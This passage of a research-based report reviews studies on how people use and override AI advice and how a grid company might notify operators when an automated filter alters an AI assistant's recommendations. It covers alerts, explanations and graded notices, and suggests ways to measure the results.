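Participants overrode the advice in 30.5 per cent of all cases: 20.8 per cent where it was right and 9.7 per cent where it was wrong. An override was therefore about twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have been three times as likely to introduce one, so participants had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but not much. Following the AI every time would have produced better results than any of the four groups achieved.

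The richer displays made people override less, whether the advice was right or wrong. This improved accuracy because the system was usually right. With the override rates in the top row, the grid operator would average 7.2 right actions out of 12, and with those in the bottom row, 7.6. She would get eight right if she always followed the filter.

Participants also gave too much weight to agreement between the photographs and specifications. Showing them that the two led to the same conclusion reduced overrides of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 per cent, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more reliable. Showing them a disagreement had almost no effect.

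That last result may not carry over to the control room. In the study, disagreement was uninformative by design, and participants never learned whether they had decided correctly. An objection from the filter is a real warning about the assistant's plan, and an operator could learn this from experience. The study's two assessments also came from a single model, whereas the filter has its own simulation.

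### Quiz teams with two AI helpers

The most encouraging evidence for showing both versions comes from a quiz tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in nine teams. On the relevant questions, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI systems, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4 per cent, and always picking the better one would have scored 77.6 per cent. The teams did better than both, and in 5.5 per cent of cases they found a right answer that neither they nor the AI systems had given at first. The calculation above leaves out the possibility that an operator who compares two poor plans may think of a better one.

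Teams switched to the correct answer 82 per cent of the time when both AI systems gave it, but only 45 per cent of the time when the systems disagreed, even if one was right. If one system gave the same wrong answer as the team, the team failed to adopt the correct answer in 64.5 per cent of cases.

An operator who sees both versions could easily end up in that position. Suppose her first thought is to take the neighbouring line out of service. The assistant's original plan includes the same step, and only the filtered version differs. She would then have more reason to stick with the mistake than if she had never seen the original.

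The quiz players may also have had unusual advantages. People often recognise a quiz answer once somebody says it, whereas nobody can tell on sight that a grid plan is safe. The players were enthusiasts who could confer, and they got better at using the AI systems over the tournament. Gor and colleagues also observed teams without assigning them different displays, so they can't say which part of the display helped.

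### Second opinions

An overseer's objection is a kind of second opinion, and other researchers have tested how second opinions affect people's use of AI advice. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI model that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 participants, some also saw another person's judgement of each review. Those who did followed the model's wrong advice less often but rejected more of its right advice. They took longer, and their accuracy didn't change significantly.

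A second experiment gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model. Lu and colleagues suggest that second opinions did little to improve accuracy because they so often contradicted the model when it was right. This is less of a problem for the grid filter, which rejected only four of the assistant's 190 correct recommendations.

In a third experiment, people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the model. Because they chose to ask, they may have been more careful to begin with. The result weakly supports showing the assistant's original plan at the press of a button instead of all the time.

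*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) examined what happens when one of three AI advisers dissents. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They answered once before seeing the advice and once after. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI majority's.

| Task | Took up correct advice: unanimous | Took up correct advice: one dissenter | Kept own right answer: unanimous | Kept own right answer: one dissenter |
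|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| **Reoffending** | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| **Dating** | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser on the panel dissented, people kept their own right answers much more often but accepted correct advice much less often. Their final accuracy in these cases was, if anything, slightly lower. The researchers didn't choose when an adviser would dissent, so the cases that split the panel may have been harder.

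Another option is to ask a second person. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When people disagreed with AI advice, they rejected it in 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong and 66 per cent where it was right. That ratio, about 1.2 to one, is well short of the two to one the grid operator would need.

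Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case separately, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle any disagreement. By their calculations, this would beat ordinary AI advice in all ten sets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person would side with the AI more often when it was right but would catch fewer of its mistakes, rejecting wrong answers in 47 per cent of disagreements. A grid company that wanted a colleague to catch the filter's bad alterations might therefore be disappointed, and it would also have to staff the extra post.

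### Explanations

If operators can't easily choose between two versions, giving them a reason for the alteration might help, though research on explanations offers only limited support for this. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues found much the same in a trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which could have exposed the bias, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

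Fluent reasons written by language models have a similar effect. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether examples of praise for students were effective. GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80 per cent of the time. Tutors followed 66 per cent of the wrong advice when it came without written reasons and 75 per cent when it came with them. The other participants followed 76 and 80 per cent. The reasons did not significantly improve accuracy.

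In the used-car experiment, explanations improved accuracy. People followed right advice more often. They also overrode wrong advice slightly less often, though that drop could be chance. Mishra and colleagues don't take this as evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong. They suggest that the explanations described how the system reached its conclusion but gave people no new evidence about the car. Berger and colleagues looked at 16 displays with explanations and found no clear pattern of people getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

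Explanations that cite specific evidence might work better. In the quiz tournament, teams were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. Players also liked explanations that contained quotations or echoed the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Only grounding in evidence ranked high both for predicting correct answers and for winning players' trust.

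For similar reasons, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should spend less effort on explaining opaque models after the fact and more on having experts verify the models' outputs. It is a position paper with no experiment, but its argument fits the grid case, where it is more important for an operator to know whether the line will overload than to know how the filter works.

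### Explaining what the overseer removed

The closest experiment to telling operators about an alteration concerns privacy. For *Examining the Effect of Explanations of AI Privacy Redaction in AI-mediated Interactions*, Kaushik, Sap and Onoue (2026) had 180 people ask a simulated researcher about a study's results. Software removed private details, such as participants' names and ages, before passing on the answers. One group saw only the redacted answers. A second group also got a sentence or two about why the software had withheld information, and a third got a longer account of its steps.

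People who received explanations believed more strongly than those who didn't that the system protected privacy, but the two groups' ratings of its reliability and safety didn't differ significantly. Explanations seemed to help most when the software had removed a lot.

The software protected privacy in at least 98 per cent of test cases, so the participants' extra confidence was justified. But they never saw the original answers, so they could not have known it was justified. An equally well-written explanation might have reassured them about a system that removed the wrong things, much as random citations raised trust in a chatbot.

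The longer explanations also leaked some of the private details they discussed, until the researchers ran them through the same redaction software. A hospital whose overseer removes a patient's name has the same problem, because a notice that quoted the original text would reveal the name. In such cases, the notice can only describe the type of information removed.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

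A designer can also try to change how people think about the advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people stop and think, for example by having them commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. According to Miller, this slightly reduced over-reliance but made no significant difference to overall performance, and participants liked it less than the other displays. He reports that the researchers attributed this to people's dislike of mental effort.

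Later studies suggest that the protection is weak. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned nearly half of the answers they had got right on their own (94 of 203). Two displays meant to prompt reflection, one with questions from the AI and one that asked participants how confident they were, did not significantly improve accuracy, though only 18 people tried each.

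Committing to an answer can also make people defend it. The quiz teams gave their own answers first and kept 98 per cent of the right ones, but they also held on to wrong ones when an AI system agreed with them. Over-reliance and stubbornness have opposite effects, and which is stronger seems to depend on the task and on people's confidence.

The grid company couldn't sensibly ask its operator to decide first on all 200 recommendations in a shift. It could ask only when the filter had altered something, but she would soon learn that the request meant an alteration, so it would serve as a notice. The request would be most useful when her own view of the grid is likely to add something and she has several minutes to form one.

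### What to put in the notice

A notice can contain a reason, the original text, or evidence that the operator can check. Checkable evidence has the best support, though that support comes mainly from the quiz tournament and Le and colleagues' experiments, neither of which involved an overseer. An operator is most likely to catch a bad alteration when she knows a fact that the filter has wrong, such as a line limit that engineers have since raised. Checkable evidence would also help her notice the error, so the notice should state the limit the filter used, in megawatts. If it said only "The original plan would overload the coastal line", she would know the reason but couldn't see that the limit was out of date.

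A reason without such evidence is more likely to persuade the operator than to help her judge the alteration. Giving one is useful if the filter is usually right and operators reject too many of its corrections, but it is a poor way to catch the filter's errors. An inquiry may want the reason on record anyway.

The evidence for showing operators the original text is mixed. An operator needs it to restore a good plan, and it may help her find a third option. But it also shows her the assistant's errors, which can confirm her own. None of these experiments compared altered advice with and without the original beside it. Until one does, it seems safer to show the filter's version by default and keep the original one click away, except where the filter has blocked advice without replacing it.

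Expertise makes less difference than one might expect. The trained tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment followed less wrong advice than other participants, but they also rejected so much right advice that they were less accurate overall. They had been no better than the others at the task without AI, so their training may not have given them much advantage. The strongest quiz teams also tended to use their AI helpers too little, and Berger and colleagues found that people who were good at a task were not consistently better at telling right AI advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment, however, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often. A grid company should therefore care less about an operator's seniority than about whether she has information the filter lacks. If she does, the original plan and the filter's figures are worth reviewing. A trainee without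 that information would do better to follow the filter and ask a colleague if something looks odd.

Time limits matter more, although none of these experiments varied them. Written reasons increased the tutors' average time per decision from about six seconds to ten, and second opinions also slowed people down. Comparing two grid plans would take far longer. An operator with 20 seconds to act needs one instruction and the figure behind it, but if she has ten minutes, she can open the original advice, check the limit and phone the engineers.

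## Notices graded by importance and timing

A deployer can interrupt the operator about a few alterations, mark others quietly, and keep the rest in a record for her or an engineer to read later. Norman wanted unobtrusive feedback, and control-room engineers want routine messages kept off the alarm list, so both might accept this. It is hard to decide which alterations should get which kind of notice.

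### Interrupting messages and passive marks

Hospitals have the most experience of choosing whether an alert should interrupt. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* explains that an *interruptive* alert makes clinicians respond before they can continue using the patient's record, while a *non-interruptive* one lets them carry on. A San Francisco hospital chose a coloured box at the side of the screen for its anaesthetists because a pop-up might appear while a patient was in serious trouble. A pop-up could interrupt a grid operator at an equally bad moment.

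Forcing people to stop can work. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme that made doctors telephone the laboratory before repeating any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors phoned to override only 3 per cent of the blocks, and the scheme saved about $184,000 over two years, not counting the doctors' time. These figures don't measure how many of the abandoned tests patients needed.

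It is also easier to show that alerts improve prescribing than that they improve patients' health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found improved prescribing in eight of 13 randomised trials. Only two of the 13 reported that patients did better, and ten didn't report patient outcomes. One trial ended early because of unintended consequences.

Few researchers have compared the two forms directly. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built two versions of an alert recommending a heart-failure drug, a pop-up during ordering and an item in a sidebar. They randomly assigned hospital staff to use them, but studied only usability, so the results can't show whether more patients would get the drug. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* calls pop-ups the least preferred way to get more alerts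 accepted. However, people can overlook quieter signals, as the pilots in Norman's fuel-leak example overlooked the turned control wheel.

The evidence for passive marks on AI text is mostly about what people like. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, showed 208 people an AI answer with its source. They scored parts of the answer by how well they matched the source and coloured them from red to green. People preferred colouring on every phrase and found it easier to check than plain text. They also trusted the system more when they saw the scores, although about half the answer in the first experiment was wrong. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors. In Do and Geyer's biography experiment, which did test people's judgements, accurate orange highlights worked worse than hiding the errors.

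*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* sensibly suggests that how much an alert interrupts should depend on how critical it is and what else the clinician is doing. By that rule, the same alteration could justify interrupting an operator on a quiet night but only marking the advice during a storm.

### Detail on request

A button that reveals the original advice takes no attention until the operator presses it, but she needs a reason to press it. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, first gave its clinicians an AI checker that worked only on request. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), the clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often didn't act on correct feedback. That is heavy use for an optional tool, but the other visits went unchecked,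 and clinicians who don't suspect a mistake are the least likely to ask for a check.

The button is therefore more useful beside a visible mark. Manzey and colleagues found that people were much less likely to ignore unreliable alarms when they could check the alarms against other data. This held even when checking took more effort, but it depended on their workload from other tasks. An operator may open the details when work is calm but not in an emergency.

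The security company CrowdStrike sells a filter that removes sensitive data from what employees type into AI services. The employee sees a banner with a notice that company policy changed the text and a reference number to quote to support staff. CrowdStrike's customers can turn the banner off. In a control room, a reference number would let the operator phone an engineer about a specific alteration.

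### Summaries, logs and statements beforehand

The closest evidence on end-of-shift summaries comes from hospital wards that monitor patients continuously. *From perception to response* reports that when nurses reviewed trends at set times instead of receiving alarms, they had fewer immediate alerts but became responsible for noticing problems at the scheduled review. Someone must likewise have time to read an end-of-shift summary. The operator starting a shift may find it more useful than the one leaving, because she is about to rely on the assistant. A summary such as "Twelve alterations, seven involving the coastal line, twice last week's rate" would be more informative to her than a list of all twelve.

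A log for engineers takes none of the operator's attention, but somebody has to use it. Penda's managers could see more than 8,000 checks a day. They reduced these to one figure for each clinician, the share of visits that ended with a serious warning unresolved, and coached clinicians individually.

The company can also tell operators in advance what the filter changes and how often it is wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested five kinds of introduction to an AI system for assessing skin lesions on 418 people in Britain. One warned that blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the result. Only this warning reliably affected how well people's trust matched the system's performance, and only in their ratings of individual cases. The match depended considerably more on which 15 cases people saw than on which introduction they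 got.

Their calibration didn't improve as they went through the cases, but they weren't told which of the system's answers were right. A grid operator may get that feedback eventually. The statement takes so little effort that it is worth making anyway. In the one-shift example, operators could be told that the filter changes about 12 recommendations in 200, gets four of those wrong and misses two other errors.

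### Alarms that show likelihood in steps

A *likelihood alarm* has more than two states, such as "OK", "warning" and "alarm", depending on how probable it is that something is wrong. In several laboratory studies, people responded to more true alerts and fewer false ones with these alarms than with on/off alarms, especially when they were busy and false alarms were common. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey combined likelihood alarms with a way to check each alarm, since both are meant to stop people ignoring a system that has often been wrong.

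Other results are mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites a simulator study by Lee and colleagues in which graded warnings led to fewer inappropriate responses than single-stage ones, and drivers trusted the graded warnings more. The drivers were distracted and the hazard was always a braking car ahead, so the result may not apply to an attentive operator facing a less obvious problem. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three alert levels over two in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007).

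Graded notices can help only if the grades separate good alterations from bad ones. Suppose the filter puts a strong mark on five of its 12 alterations, including three of the four bad ones, and a faint mark on the other seven. The operator checks 80 per cent of the strong marks, 20 per cent of the faint ones and 10 per cent of the unmarked advice, which contains two more errors. With about 24 checks, she catches an average of 2.8 of the six errors. If the filter assigned the strong marks to alterations at random, she would catch 2.0 with the same number of checks.

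The filter could use its simulation to grade the notices. If the assistant's plan would have loaded the coastal line to 150 per cent of its limit, the filter was almost certainly right to reject it. At 101 per cent, a slightly outdated limit could make the filter wrong. Close calls should therefore get more prominent notices, which is the reverse of grading by danger. Grading by danger is still better when the operator has to act at once.

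### A traffic light for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda replaced its on-request checker with one that runs in the background, and tested it in 2025 with OpenAI, which paid for the study. The software checks the notes each time a clinician leaves a part of the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds nothing of concern and a yellow bell if it finds something of moderate concern. The clinician can ignore the bell. A red result opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician doesn't have to change the decision.

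Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Doctors who didn't know which group they were looking at rated a sample of the records. After a month's introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Slightly fewer of their patients said they weren't feeling better, but that difference could be due to chance.

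The pop-ups did little by themselves to get clinicians to act on warnings. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, even though one group had to acknowledge each warning and the other never saw any. The rate fell to 20 per cent with the tool, against 40 per cent without it, only after weeks in which Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked.

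The colours did carry information. The table shows how often the doctors found an error, by the last colour the software gave.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| **Tests ordered** | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| **Diagnosis** | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| **Treatment** | 68% | 54% | 34% |

About one in five cases with a green tick still had a diagnostic error, and the colours did not predict errors in tests. These figures are rough because the doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. A control room with a slow filter might need something similar, but "check finished" would be a safer label than a tick, which suggests approval.

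Timing mattered too. An early version ran its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A notice to the grid operator should likewise arrive before she phones the power station.

The study compared the tool with no tool, so it can't show whether three colours work better than one. The software also commented on clinicians' own decisions without changing them. Clinicians with the tool learned to avoid some mistakes, and the share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45 to 35 per cent. An operator who received notices would learn about her assistant's mistakes instead of her own.

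### Five models that check a sixth

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for commercial software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other models examine each scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the software. It leaves the software's result unchanged but tells the radiologist to have more confidence in it than usual, about the same, or less.

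On 2,919 scans, the software was wrong in 35 per cent of cases where at least one of the five models disagreed with it and in 9 per cent where all five agreed. The 138 errors in cases where all five agreed mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. Fang and colleagues worry that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. The grid filter would have the same weakness if its simulation used the same outdated line limit as the assistant.

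They also calculated when low-confidence warnings would be worth the extra work. If 5 per cent of patients have a bleed, reviewing doubtful positive results would improve accuracy on positive results by 38 per cent, with false alarms in only 0.14 per cent of cases. Reviewing doubtful negative results would improve accuracy by 0.4 per cent, with false alarms in 1.4 per cent of cases. The second gain is small because nearly all negative results are already right when bleeds are rare. A grid company should therefore set separate thresholds for different kinds of advice.

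No radiologist used the monitor in this study. The calculation assumes that radiologists always correct the cases the monitor flags, but the research on alerts gives little reason to expect this.

### Safety filters that take the controls

Some automated overseers override a person's actions instead of altering the advice they read. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, then prevent collisions. This order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

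The system must notify the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. It must also tell the pilot when the aircraft is flying too slowly for a recovery to work, which fits Billings's rule that automation should never fail silently. Pilots learn about the system in training and see its cues on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of them. They can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off.

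The designers worked hard to avoid nuisance activations. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off. A control room could handle notices that can wait in the same way, interrupting the operator only if she hasn't reacted by the time an attentive colleague would have.

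We can't tell how much the display cues contributed to pilots' trust in this system, because the familiar manoeuvre, the off switch and the rarity of false alarms also helped to earn it. A racing-simulator experiment leaves the same question open. In *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), 83 people drove with one of two safety filters or none. One filter took over completely at the last moment, and the other made smaller, smoother corrections. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction to the steering, throttle or brakes.

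The smooth filter was active for 30 per cent of the driving time, compared with 20 per cent for the abrupt one, but its corrections were about 40 per cent smaller on average. Drivers felt more in control with the smooth filter, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied. People may therefore mind large interventions more than frequent ones, which supports grading notices by how much the advice changed.

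The experiment didn't test the arrows, because both filters displayed them by the same rule and nobody drove with a filter but without arrows. Oh and colleagues say the cues may reduce confusion but could change people's driving in unintended ways, and they call for more research.

### Six alterations in the control room

The table applies these forms to six alterations the grid filter might make.

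| Alteration | Form of notice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Replaced a line's nickname with its official name** | Engineers' log | The operator would do the same thing either way |
| **Changed a cut in output from 50 to 52 megawatts** | Detail on request | The plan is the same, but she can look if the figure surprises her |
| **Replaced the plan for the neighbouring line with a cut in the power station's output** | Passive mark giving the line limit used, with the original one click away | She may know that engineers have raised the limit |
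| **Removed advice to disconnect the northern line, with no replacement** | Interrupting message | The line is still overloaded and she has no advice |
| **Corrected advice she followed 20 minutes ago** | Passive mark, then an interrupting message if she hasn't acted in five minutes | She must undo something, but has an hour before a line overheats |
| **Removed the same out-of-date weather remark for the seventh time** | End-of-shift summary and engineers' log | No single correction matters, but the repetition points to a fault |

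Software could sort most alterations this way without judging whether the filter was right. It would need data on whether the action changed, by how much, whether anything replaced it and whether the operator had already acted. Grading small changes needs care, because a change of two megawatts can matter when a line is close to its limit.

Graded notices have the same problem as partial notices, because an unmarked recommendation may not be the assistant's own. Under these rules, unmarked advice might contain a wording fix or a small change in a number, but never a different action. The operator can rely on that only if the company tells her the rule and follows it, so the company's statement beforehand matters more than under the other policies.

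Messages that interrupt operators must also be rare. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from oil refineries that 5 per cent of alarms should have emergency priority, 15 per cent high priority and 80 per cent low. With 12 alterations a shift, that would allow about three emergency notices every five shifts. If the filter blocks advice without a replacement more often than that, the company should give the filter better backup advice.

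A company could also vary notices by how much each operator seems to trust the assistant. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that warns users when its estimate of their trust exceeds its estimate of its own trustworthiness. The gap narrowed after corrections in all six cases of over-trust where corrections were observed, but the researchers didn't test whether the corrections caused this. The chatbot also didn't respond sooner when the stakes were higher, so this approach isn't ready for a control room.

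### What to measure

The easiest measure is how often operators open notices. A low rate for interrupting messages would be worrying, but a passive mark that already shows the line limit may not need opening. The hospital study of interruptive alerts found that administrators judged alerts by whether they worked as designed and met regulations, while clinicians judged them by whether they changed patients' care. Counting opened notices is closer to the administrators' test.

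A better measure is the share of unwarranted alterations that operators reverse, reported alongside the share of warranted ones they reverse by mistake. Engineers should decide afterwards which alterations were warranted, without relying on the filter's output. Penda's count of unresolved red warnings came from the same software that issued them, so clinicians could lower the count just by doing whatever cleared the warnings, and the independent doctors' ratings were needed as a check.

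The company also needs to know how operators treat advice that comes without a notice. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms affect both how people respond to alerts and how much they relax when there is no alert, so measuring only responses to alerts would miss part of the effect. Because real missed errors are rare, trainers can plant wrong recommendations without notices in simulator sessions and record how many the operators find.

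The same sessions could compare notices with silent correction if the software showed notices to only a random half of the operators. For the other half, it would log the notices it would have shown, much as Penda's software did for clinicians without the tool. If operators found 30 per cent of planted errors without notices and 10 per cent with them, the company would need about 60 planted errors in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if a few operators accounted for most of the results.
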